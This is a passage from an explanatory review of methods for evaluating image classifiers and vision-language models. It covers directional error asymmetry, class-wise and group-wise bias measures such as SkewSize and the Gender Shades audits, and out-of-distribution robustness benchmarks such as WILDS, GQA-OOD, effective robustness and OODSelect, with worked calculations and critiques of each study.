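The model's recall is similar for fear (40%) and happiness (47%), but its errors differ. It labeled 18 of the 24 misclassified happy faces "neutral", compared with only one of the 27 misclassified fearful faces. It labeled the other 26 fearful faces with the wrong emotion.

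To measure direction, Agarwal and colleagues subtract one rate of confusion from its reverse. If f(r → c) is the share of class r that the model labels c, then

directional asymmetry = f(r → c) − f(c → r)

For disappointment and neutral, the difference is 26/45 − 1/45, or 0.56. For anger and disgust, which the model mistook for each other about equally often, it is 0.02. Agarwal and colleagues argue that if two emotions merely looked alike, the model would confuse them equally in both directions. They conclude that the model defaults to common emotions when it is uncertain.

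The matrix supports only part of this conclusion. Happiness is one of the common emotions, yet its asymmetry with neutral is 0.38 (18/45 − 1/45), the same as for anxiety (19/45 − 2/45). The model uses "neutral" too often for many emotions, both common and rare. Faint expressions could produce the same asymmetry without any preference for common labels, because a slightly disappointed face can look neutral but a neutral face shows no disappointment.

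### Emotion words in books

Agarwal and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' training data. Because the developers do not publish those data, the researchers instead used how often each emotion word appears in Google's collection of scanned books. They then measured the correlation between a word's frequency in English books and the model's F1 across the 11 emotions, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL.

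These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 11 points. A standard 95% interval for Gemini's correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.94. Frequencies in Chinese books gave correlations of 0.63 and 0.75, which Agarwal and colleagues take as further support. But the English and Chinese frequencies correlate at 0.88, so the Chinese figures add little independent evidence.

Even a precise correlation would not establish the cause. People may write more often about emotions that are also easier to see in a face, or easier for annotators to agree on. The study includes MAE-DFER, a specialised network trained on videos rather than text. The correlation between its F1 scores and Gemini's, calculated from the published class scores, is also 0.79, so both models do worse on much the same emotions. This does not rule out frequency as a cause, because the clips used to train MAE-DFER also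 included far more of some emotions than others. Agarwal and colleagues describe the book counts as a "non-causal" proxy.

An experiment is better evidence than a correlation, and they ran one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, which means training it further, on about 1,500 clips with equal numbers of each emotion. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall:

| On the 495 test clips | Before | After |
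|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 135 | 164 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.245 | 0.315 |
| Clips labelled "neutral" | 190 | 59 |
| Clips labelled "helplessness" | 2 | 117 |
| Neutral clips recognised | 29 | 15 |
| Helpless clips recognised | 0 | 23 |
| Disappointed clips recognised | 2 | 1 |

F1 rose for ten of the 11 emotions, so the model had some ability to recognise most of the rare ones. But much of the bias only changed direction. The model now overused "helplessness", and four out of five clips it gave that label showed something else. An evaluator who looked only at recall would see it rise from 0% to 51% for helplessness and might report a success.

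The experiment also does not show how much of the gain came from balance. It compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, and training on labelled clips could help even if some emotions were more common than others. To isolate the effect of balance, researchers would have to fine-tune one copy of the model on balanced clips and another on the same number of unbalanced ones.

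### When the right answer is beyond dispute

The direction of errors is hard to study with emotions because the labels are uncertain and the classes overlap. Eye charts have neither problem. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed four commercial chatbots charts of the letter E facing left, right, up or down. The table gives results for two of the chatbots in their default mode. In the first four rows, every letter on the chart faced the same way.

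| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Letters facing down | 100% | 1.4% |
| Letters facing up | 0% | 0% |
| Letters facing left | 99.5% | 11% |
| Letters facing right | at least 88% | at least 88% |
| Accuracy over all the E charts | 76.3% | 43.0% |
| Most common wrong answer | "down" (80% of errors) | "right" (59% of errors) |

If the errors were random, each direction would receive roughly a quarter of them. Both chatbots' errors were far from evenly spread. Claude read most directions well but mistook up for down, while Gemini tended to answer "right" whatever the chart showed. The full confusion matrix can distinguish a specific confusion like Claude's from a default answer like Gemini's, but the share of errors that fall on one label cannot, because it is high in both cases.

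Wasif and colleagues report a 95% interval of 74.9% to 77.7% for Claude's accuracy. That interval is too narrow because, on charts where all 61 letters faced the same way, a chatbot almost always gave the same answer for every letter. Those 61 answers amount to little more than one observation.

### Comparing errors before and after a change

Developers often replace a network with a smaller version that needs less computation, then check that accuracy is still about as high. In *Measure Twice, Cut Once*, Blakeney, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) propose two measures of how unevenly this change affects the classes. Both use the false-negative rate, the share of a class's pictures that the classifier misses (1 − recall), and the false-positive rate, the share of all other pictures that it wrongly assigns to the class.

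The calculation starts with the relative change in each rate for each class k:

a<sub>k</sub> = (new false-negative rate − old false-negative rate) / old false-negative rate

b<sub>k</sub> = (new false-positive rate − old false-positive rate) / old false-positive rate

Each class is now a point with coordinates a<sub>k</sub> and b<sub>k</sub>. If ā and b̄ are the averages over the K classes, then

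Combined Error Variance = (1 / K) × Σ [(a<sub>k</sub> − ā)² + (b<sub>k</sub> − b̄)²]

Symmetric Distance Error = (1 / K) × Σ |a<sub>k</sub> − b<sub>k</sub>|

Combined Error Variance is high if the change affected some classes very differently from others. Symmetric Distance Error is high if misses and false alarms changed by different proportions within classes, for example because the new model assigns one label more often.

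The two classifiers for the camera in the wood make a convenient example. The second is the one that reports animals more readily.

| Class | Misses, original | Misses, second | a | False alarms, original | False alarms, second | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2% | 12.5% | +5.25 | 28.5% | 11% | −0.61 |
| Deer | 20% | 16% | −0.20 | 2.6% | 8.2% | +2.18 |
| Fox | 80% | 40% | −0.50 | 0.7% | 5.5% | +6.43 |

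The averages are ā = 1.52 and b̄ = 2.67. The squared distances from that point are 24.7 for empty frames, 3.2 for deer and 18.2 for foxes, so Combined Error Variance is 15.4. Symmetric Distance Error is (5.86 + 2.38 + 6.93) / 3, or 5.1.

These numbers are hard to interpret alone, so Blakeney and colleagues divide them by the values for a program that labels pictures at random. For the camera, those values would be about 565 and 28.7, so the normalised scores are 0.027 and 0.18.

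### What pruning did to the weaker classes

Blakeney and colleagues used the measures to study pruning, which shrinks a network by removing parts of it. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, after cutting the training pictures of 15 classes to between 10% and 50% of their original number. They expected pruning to reduce accuracy most on these classes. They also combined pruning with several forms of distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one. In the form called AT + KD, the smaller network imitates both the larger network's output probabilities and its internal maps of which parts of a picture matter.

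| Method | Accuracy | Combined Error Variance | Symmetric Distance Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning alone | 77.2% | 0.0093 | 0.27 |
| Pruning with AT + KD | 77.1% | 0.0019 | 0.13 |
| Pruning with PKT, another form of distillation | 79.0% | 0.0048 | 0.20 |

Pruning alone and pruning with AT + KD are almost equally accurate, but pruning alone has five times the error variance. After pruning alone, the rate of misses changed by 300% for some classes. The most accurate method, PKT, lies between the two on both measures, so choosing by accuracy would not have found the method with the most even errors.

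The experiment shows that two compressed networks with the same accuracy can distribute their errors very differently. It is unclear how serious the difference is, because both measures use relative changes. A rise in misses from 2% to 4% counts as much as one from 20% to 40%. In a class with 100 test pictures, the first rise is two extra errors, which could easily be chance, and the second is 20. If a class started with no errors of one kind, calculating the relative change would require dividing by zero.

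Relative changes can hide a widening gap. Suppose misses rise from 2% to 4% in one class and from 20% to 40% in another, and false alarms double in both. Every relative change is +1, so both measures are zero, but the difference in recall between the classes has grown from 18 points to 36.

The measures also don't show whether a change was for the better. Blakeney and colleagues interpret a higher Combined Error Variance as more class-wise bias in the new model. The camera example contradicts this, since the second classifier recognises three times as many foxes as the original and has a smaller gap between its best and worst recall. Going back from the second classifier to the original would widen that gap, yet it gives a Combined Error Variance of only 1.8. The measures are best used as a prompt to check the class-by-class rates. Blakeney and colleagues found no threshold that separates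 biased models from unbiased ones, and they note that the scores cannot identify the source of a bias.

The same arithmetic can compare one group of people with the whole test set. Blakeney and colleagues trained a network to recognise hair colour in photos of celebrities. Its accuracy was 92.3% on men and 92.1% on everyone else, but its Combined Error Variance was 0.14 for men and 0.005 for everyone else. The network was much worse at recognising blond hair on men and more likely to mislabel their hair as grey.

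### Errors that depend on group

*Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues, 2024) introduces SkewSize, a measure for detecting errors like those directly. For each true class, it measures how strongly the model's predictions are associated with a group attribute, such as gender, the background of the picture, or the hospital or camera the picture came from.

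In the following invented example, a model names the occupation of 100 female and 100 male doctors.

| True class: doctor | Predicted doctor | Predicted nurse | Predicted surgeon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 18 | 2 | 100 |
| Men | 80 | 2 | 18 | 100 |

When the model is wrong, it mostly labels women as nurses and men as surgeons. Comparing recall misses this bias because recall is 80% for both groups.

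The calculation compares each count with the number expected if gender made no difference, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of pictures. Here that gives 80 doctors, 10 nurses and 10 surgeons in each row. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by its expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 4 × 8² / 10 = 25.6

The four terms come from the "nurse" and "surgeon" cells, since the "doctor" cells match exactly. Cramér's V turns this into a score between 0 (no association) and 1 (perfect association):

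V = √(χ² / (N × d))

where N is the number of pictures and d is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. With N = 200 and d = 1, V is √0.128, or 0.36. Albuquerque and colleagues call values below 0.1 negligible, 0.1 to 0.3 small, 0.3 to 0.5 medium and anything higher large.

Those bands can mislead when a model is accurate. If two groups of equal size have the same recall, V cannot exceed √(1 − recall), which is 0.45 at 80% recall and 0.22 at 95%. The effect in a highly accurate class would therefore count as "small" even if gender completely determined every wrong answer. An evaluator who wants to know only how the errors differ can leave out the correct answers. For the 40 misjudged doctors alone, V is 0.80.

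Chance also raises V above zero. If gender had no effect and the model used 11 labels on 200 pictures, V would typically be around 0.2. Albuquerque and colleagues reduce this problem by dropping labels with an expected count below five.

### One score from many classes

To compare whole models, Albuquerque and colleagues calculate V for each of the K true classes and then take the skewness of those values:

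SkewSize = [(1 / K) × Σ (V<sub>k</sub> − V̄)³] / [(1 / K) × Σ (V<sub>k</sub> − V̄)²]<sup>3/2</sup>

This follows the published code. The formula printed in the paper lacks the 1 / K terms and could never exceed 1, but some of the reported scores are higher than that. Skewness is positive when most values are low and a few are much higher, so a higher SkewSize is meant to be better. For example, SkewSize is 2.67 if V is 0 for nine occupations and 0.4 for the tenth, and −2.67 if V is 0.4 for nine and 0 for the tenth.

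But skewness depends on the shape of a distribution and not on its level. Raising every V by 0.5, so that nine occupations have 0.5 and one has 0.9, leaves SkewSize at 2.67 even though the model is now strongly biased on all ten. The published code also drops any class in which the model gave every picture the same answer, including classes it labelled perfectly. The V for each class is therefore more useful than the single score.

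Those values worked well in a controlled test. The researchers trained networks to recognise three shapes in three colours, each time removing the green examples of one shape from the training data. V rose to about 0.70 for the affected shape and stayed at 0.03 or below for the others. Two common fairness measures, which compare how often each group receives a given label, also detected the bias, but spread it across the shapes that the network confused with the affected one. They would likewise register the doctors' problem under "nurse" and "surgeon".

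Albuquerque and colleagues tested models on AI-generated pictures of ImageNet classes with 23 backgrounds. Models with similar accuracy had clearly different SkewSize scores. One network was about equally accurate on blue socks and on socks lying on a road, but it made different errors on the two, and the researchers suggested that it associated roads with running shoes.

They also asked three versions of BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023, for the occupations of people in generated pictures. These are some of the results for the version trained to follow instructions:

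| Occupation | Accuracy | Average minus worst group's accuracy | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinarian | 79.1% | 0.1 points | 0.15 |
| Writer | 80.2% | 0.6 points | 0.26 |
| Doctor | 90.3% | 7.3 points | 0.29 |
| Nurse | 51.7% | 35.8 points | 0.73 |
| Philosopher | 34.9% | 34.7 points | 0.93 |

Accuracy alone would have revealed the model's gender bias for nurses and philosophers, but not for writers. The model was almost equally accurate on female and male writers, yet its answers still depended on gender.

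Of the two versions without instruction training, the larger had the lower, and therefore worse, SkewSize, at −0.05 against 0.23 on occupations and 0.36 against 1.21 on sports. It also had more occupations with a medium or large V, so its worse result does not depend on skewness alone. The instruction-trained version had the highest SkewSize on both tasks, at 0.60 and 1.26. But three models are too few to show that size increases bias or that instruction training reduces it, especially since the instruction-trained version is built on a different language model.

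The generated pictures add another uncertainty. If the image generator tends to draw female doctors in nurses' uniforms, part of the measured association comes from the generator rather than the classifier. V cannot separate the two sources because it measures only association, not cause.

### Reporting by group since *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the historical model for reporting results by group, tested three commercial programs that label faces as female or male and published the error rate for every combination of gender and skin type. Existing test sets had too few dark-skinned women, so the researchers collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They ran the tests in April and May 2017.

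| Group | Share of test set | Errors, Microsoft | Errors, Face++ | Errors, IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Errors can be concentrated in one combination of skin type and gender. Face++ misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women as men but almost never misclassified darker-skinned men. Its overall error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned people does not show this difference. When there are only two labels, anyone misclassified must have been given the other label, so recall for each gender within each skin type gives the complete pattern of errors. The evaluator needs a confusion matrix for each group if there are more labels.

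Buolamwini and Gebru also considered whether photo quality could explain the result, since the European photos tended to be sharper. They repeated the analysis on the South African photos alone, which were similar to one another in quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%.

Two row labels in the original tables are swapped. The figures labelled "PPV", which usually means precision, are recalls, and those labelled "TPR", which usually means recall, are precisions. Microsoft's results confirm this, because accuracy equals the average of the recalls for each class, weighted by the class's share of the test set. Weighting Microsoft's "PPV" of 89.3% for women and 97.4% for men in this way gives 93.8%, which matches its published accuracy of 93.7% apart from rounding.

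By August 2018, all three companies had released new versions, and researchers ran the test again. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM, though darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at all three. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the 2017 audit had not covered, misjudged 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This contrast suggests that the public audit helped prompt the improvements, but it is not proof, because there are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that similar concerns applied to face recognition, which matches faces to identities.

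The repeat audit left out any photo in which a program failed to detect a face. If such failures are more common in one group, error rates on the remaining photos understate how often the program fails on that group. An audit should therefore also report the number of undetected faces for each group.

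## Testing known classes in new settings

The camera's recalls of 98%, 80% and 20% measure the classifier's performance in one wood. The evaluator needs shifted images from settings that supplied no training data to find out how it would perform in another.

### Holding out whole settings

A setting can be a hospital, a camera site, a country, a year or a style of picture, such as sketches when the training data were photos. The evaluator sets aside every picture from some settings before training. Splitting individual pictures at random is not enough, because the classifier would then see every background during training and could learn that pictures with a certain fallen log usually contain no animal.

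*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten tests of this kind. One uses about 203,000 wildlife photos from 323 camera sites. According to *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), 243 cameras supply photos for training, 32 others for validation and another 48 for the final test. Developers use the validation cameras for decisions such as when to stop training. If they used the test cameras for this, those cameras would influence the classifier, and the test would no longer measure how it performs in new settings.

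Koh and colleagues also held back some photos that the training cameras took on separate dates, to measure performance on familiar data. They removed test photos of any species missing from the training set, since the classifier has no label for those.

One held-out setting can give a misleading result. In another of the ten tests, a network looks for tumours in small patches of tissue from five Dutch hospitals. Trained on three of the hospitals, it averaged 84.9% accuracy on the fourth and 70.3% on the fifth, which the researchers chose because its images looked the most distinctive. The scores on the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. That hospital supplied 85,054 patches, but they came from only ten slides, so they provide far less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated patches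 would.

Blurring existing test pictures or adding noise to them is easier than collecting new photos, but it is a poor substitute. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks in 213 conditions and found that a network's robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak guide to its robustness on photos collected differently.

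### The drop from familiar data

OOD accuracy is the share of shifted images that the classifier labels correctly. The simplest measure of the effect of a new setting is

drop = accuracy on familiar data − OOD accuracy

The same subtraction works for other scores. These are three of the results that Koh and colleagues report for standard training:

| Test | Score | Familiar data | Shifted images | Drop |
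|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new cameras | Macro-F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Tissue, new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Satellite images, later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |

A classifier may score lower in a new setting because the pictures there are harder, rather than because they are unfamiliar. If foxes at a new site stay further from the camera, even a classifier trained there would miss many of them. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend computing both scores on the same test pictures where possible, and changing only the training data.

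They did this for the fifth hospital by moving one of its ten slides into the training set. Average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so about 12 points of the drop came from unfamiliarity rather than harder images. The true figure is probably higher, since the network can learn only a little about how that hospital's images look from one slide.

Koh and colleagues chose tests in which the drop was large and left out several in which it was small, including one on recognising objects seen from a car in different places. These drops are therefore not typical of all new settings.

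### Class mix and lost skill

Accuracy can change with the class mix alone, as at the den and the quiet spot. To separate that effect from lost skill, suppose the evaluator tests the camera's classifier at a new site with many foxes:

| Class | Share in the wood | Share at the new site | Recall in the wood | Recall at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 80% | 50% | 98% | 95% |
| Deer | 15% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
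| Fox | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Accuracy in the wood was 91.4%. At the new site it was 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 62.5%, a drop of 28.9 points. If recall for each class had stayed the same, accuracy would have been 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 71.0%. The change in class mix therefore accounts for 20.4 points of the drop, and lower recall accounts for the other 8.5.

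In general, if class k has prevalence p<sub>k</sub> and recall r<sub>k</sub> in the familiar setting, and q<sub>k</sub> and s<sub>k</sub> in the new one, then

drop = Σ (p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>) × r<sub>k</sub> + Σ q<sub>k</sub> × (r<sub>k</sub> − s<sub>k</sub>)

The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the lost skill. Deer account for 4.0 of the 8.5 points in the second sum, foxes for 3.0 and empty frames for 1.5.

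The split between lost skill and class mix depends on which change is counted first. With the new recalls and the wood's class mix, accuracy would be 85.5%, so lost skill would account for 5.9 points and the mix for 23.0. The formula above suits someone who will use the classifier at the new site, because its second sum is how much accuracy would rise there if developers restored the old recalls. Balanced accuracy doesn't require choosing an order because it ignores the mix. It falls from 66% to 55%.

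A change in the mix of classes can also completely hide a drop in recall. The new recalls are lower for every class, yet they would give an accuracy of 92.8% at the quiet spot, where 95% of frames are empty. That is higher than the accuracy in the wood.

Chance affects this calculation too. If the evaluator collected 1,000 independent pictures at the new site, the lost skill would be 8.5 points with a standard error of about 2. The fall for deer would be clear, but the 10-point fall for foxes would have a standard error of 6 points, mostly because the original test had only 50 foxes.

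In the tissue test, half the patches in every hospital show tumours, so the class mix cannot explain the drop. The class mix is harder to rule out in the wildlife test. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, point out that this test combines unseen cameras with very uneven numbers of each animal. The test's main score, macro-F1, also changes with the class mix. Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random, which should keep the class mix roughly similar in both, but a species that few cameras record could still be much more common in one set.

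### The worst setting

An average over settings can hide low accuracy in one of them, so the evaluator can also report worst-setting accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any setting tested. Koh and colleagues use it for satellite images, which a network sorts into 62 kinds of building and land use. They train the network on images from before 2013 and test it on images from 2016 onwards. In one example, accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa, which has far fewer images in the dataset.

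Chance makes the worst of many settings look worse than it is, as it does with the worst of many classes. With hundreds of settings, the 10th percentile of accuracy is less affected by chance than the minimum, and Koh and colleagues use it for a test on product reviews that treats each reviewer as a separate setting. Settings also differ in their mix of classes, so the evaluator should compare each class's recall across settings before concluding that the classifier is worse at recognizing the classes in the setting with the lowest accuracy.

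### Rare and common answers

A classifier can also guess what a picture shows from its context. If one camera almost never records foxes, labelling everything there "empty" or "deer" is usually right. To detect this, the evaluator can score pictures for which the usual answer is correct separately from those for which it is wrong.

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, built the GQA-OOD benchmark to do this for models that answer questions about pictures. They group questions by type and subject, so that questions about the colour of roses form one group and questions about violets another. They keep only the groups with uneven answers. An answer belongs to the "tail" of its group if

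number of questions with that answer ≤ 1.2 × average number per answer in the group

and to the "head" otherwise. Tail accuracy is the share of correct answers on questions whose right answer is in the tail, and head accuracy is the same for the head.

In a made-up group of 100 questions about roses, the right answer is red 60 times, white 20, yellow 12, pink 6 and blue 2. The average is 20 per answer, so the cut-off is 24. Red is the head and the other four colours are the tail. A model that always answers "red" has an accuracy of 60% overall, 100% on the head and 0% on the tail. The tail holds 40 of the 100 questions, so its answers are less common than red, but not all of them are rare.

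The table shows some of the results of Kervadec and colleagues. The first model never sees the picture.

| Model | All | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 30.7% | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| BUTD | 46.4% | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| MCAN | 50.8% | 53.4% | 46.5% |
| BAN4 | 50.2% | 51.9% | 47.2% |
| LXMERT | 54.6% | 57.7% | 49.8% |

All of the models do worse on the tail. To check that tail accuracy falls when a model relies on common answers, the researchers trained BUTD on both a balanced set of questions and the raw, uneven set. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% with the balanced set and 59.8% with the raw set, but tail accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.9%. When they counted only the rarest answers as the tail, it fell from 24.6% to 18.3%.

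A model given a correct list of the objects in each picture, instead of the picture itself, did nearly as well on rare answers as on common ones. This suggests that models fall back on common answers partly because they fail to recognise what is in the picture.

Narrowing the gap between head and tail accuracy is not a good goal on its own. Kervadec and colleagues added three methods for reducing bias to BUTD, and all three narrowed the gap, but mainly by lowering head accuracy. Tail accuracy also fell, from 42.1% to between 30.8% and 35.7%.

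GQA-OOD uses "out-of-distribution" unusually, to include things that are rare but present in the training data, such as blue roses. The pictures need not come from a new place. The benchmark measures whether a model can answer correctly when its training data favor a different answer, which is only one of the skills it needs in a new setting. An evaluator of wildlife cameras could apply this test by treating each site as a group and calculating recall separately for the animals that are rare there.

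### Effective robustness

Comparing models by their drop has a weakness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on shifted images and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate in the new setting, but the first loses much less. More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so the question is whether a model does better than others with the same accuracy on familiar data. Taori and colleagues call this effective robustness:

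effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(accuracy on familiar data)

Here β(x) is the OOD accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with accuracy x on familiar data. To estimate it, they test many ordinary models and fit a straight line after stretching both scales near 0% and 100%:

logit(β(x)) = a + b × logit(x), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Suppose the fit gives a = −0.6 and b = 1. An ordinary model with 80% accuracy on familiar data should score about 69% on shifted images, and one with 90% should score about 83%. The first model's effective robustness is 75 − 69, or +6 points, and the second's is 76 − 83, or −7 points.

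A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is OOD accuracy with the method minus OOD accuracy without it. One test used neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people but sometimes confuse networks. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberate pixel changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on this test. But relative robustness, averaged over versions of the network ResNet-50, was −8.5 points, so the ordinary network would have been the better choice.

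Few methods helped on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even the best models trained this way gained only one or two points of effective robustness on new collections of photos. One network trained on 300 million images had none. The source of the data seems to matter more than the amount. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that shrinking a training set at random changes accuracy but not effective robustness.

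A more recent candidate is the generative classifier, which learns what pictures of each class look like and chooses the class that makes a new picture most probable. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that such a model has to account for the whole picture, so it cannot rely only on a convenient clue such as the background. When identifying blond hair in celebrity photos, their classifier was slightly less accurate overall than standard training (91.2% against 92.4%) but much more accurate on the worst group (69.4% against 50.5%). On the tissue test, its accuracy fell from 98.3% on familiar data to 90.8% on unfamiliar data, while standard training fell from 95.2% to 78.3%. The tissue comparison is harder to interpret because the generative classifier was also better on familiar data and the results are noisy.

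### Are the best models on familiar data also the best elsewhere?

Effective robustness depends on a regular relationship between a model's accuracy on the original test and its accuracy in the new setting. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found one on many tests, as they report in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). For 219 models on a re-collected version of ImageNet, a straight line through the rescaled accuracies explained 99.6% of the variation. On wildlife camera images, it explained 88% for 66 models that were first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% for 63 models trained from scratch.

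Miller and colleagues already knew that the relationship didn't hold everywhere. On the tissue test, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. Developers therefore can't assume that the best model on familiar data will be among the best in a new setting.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for less visible exceptions, where the relationship holds on average but reverses for many of the images. In an invented example, a new site has 60 fox pictures taken by day and 40 taken at night in infrared. A weak model recognises 60% of the daytime pictures and 70% of the night ones, while a stronger model recognises 90% and 50%. The stronger model is more accurate overall, at 74% to 64%,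 but 20 percentage points worse at night.

Here the evaluator knows which pictures were taken at night. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such subsets without this kind of information, using the models' errors instead. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models with different designs, starting points and training settings. They measured each model's accuracy on familiar data and recorded which shifted images it labelled correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a chosen size S on which models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse.

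There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The method instead gives each image j a weight s<sub>j</sub> between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (S − Σ s<sub>j</sub>)²

The second term, with strength λ, keeps the total weight close to S. The correlation is computed across models, so a value near 1 means that models that do better on familiar data also do better on the chosen images, and a value near −1 means that they do worse.

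The researchers trained 2,980 models on wildlife camera images from three sites and tested them on 6,122 images from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 on all the test images but −0.77 on a selected subset of about 1,000. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the remaining images looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

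The largest effect was in chest X-rays, where 1,800 models were trained on four collections to detect any abnormality and tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 test images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). The subset had almost the same mix of the two classes as the full set, so class mix does not explain the reversal. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

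### Were the subsets chosen to give this result?

One objection to OODSelect is that it chooses images because the better models get them wrong, so with thousands to choose from, it might produce a negative correlation from accidental errors alone.

Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the models. They used 60% to choose the images, 20% to choose the best version of the search and the rest to calculate the published correlations. Accidental errors in the first group would not recur in models that weren't used to choose the images. Related designs might still share mistakes, so the researchers also split the models by whole families of networks. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion held for X-rays, the example they show.

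They also compared the chosen subsets with random subsets of the same size and with the images that the most models misclassified. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends less on a few models with extreme scores.

| Test | Images chosen | All images | Chosen images | Random images | Most misclassified | Chosen images, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 1,000 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.77 | 0.89 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
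| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Tissue, one hospital | 35,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Tissue, another hospital | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photos (VLCS) | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Random subsets behave like the full set, so testing on fewer images does not cause the reversal. The most misclassified images usually give a correlation near zero or above, which indicates that OODSelect does not just select difficult images. This evidence is weaker for some smaller subsets. For example, the correlation was −0.44 on the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays, compared with −0.98 on the 7,500 selected by OODSelect.

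Together, the controls are good evidence that the reversal is real for X-rays, but they do not show how common it is. The selection used all the images and held out only the models, so nobody knows what share of patients at another hospital would show the same reversal.

### What remains uncertain

The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. For X-rays, the plotted correlation on 55,000 images is −0.60, but the same paper's results table gives −0.46 for a subset of that size. The correlation on 50,000 images is −0.83, so there is a large subset with a strong reversal whichever figure is correct. For wildlife cameras, the rank correlation on 1,000 images is only −0.22, so a few models with extreme scores may account for much of the −0.77 correlation. On 1,500 images, the two measures are closer, at −0.40 and −0.54.

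The evidence of reversal is weak in PACS, where models are trained on photos, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches. The largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as reversed has 250 images, about 6% of the total. Its correlation of −0.30 only just meets their threshold and has a standard error of 0.17, while its rank correlation is positive. They acknowledge that such a small subset may be uninformative and that some datasets may contain no reversed subset.

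The cause is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations, which are clues that help on familiar data but mislead elsewhere, such as a mark that one hospital puts on its X-rays. They did not remove any such clue to see whether the reversal disappeared. Another possible cause is that the X-ray collections followed different labelling guidelines, so a model that has learned the rules of the first four very well could score worse wherever the fifth uses different ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated.

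To describe the subsets in words, the researchers had AI models caption the images and propose what set the chosen ones apart, but the results were unreliable. For the PACS sketches, the suggestions included "extreme weather conditions".

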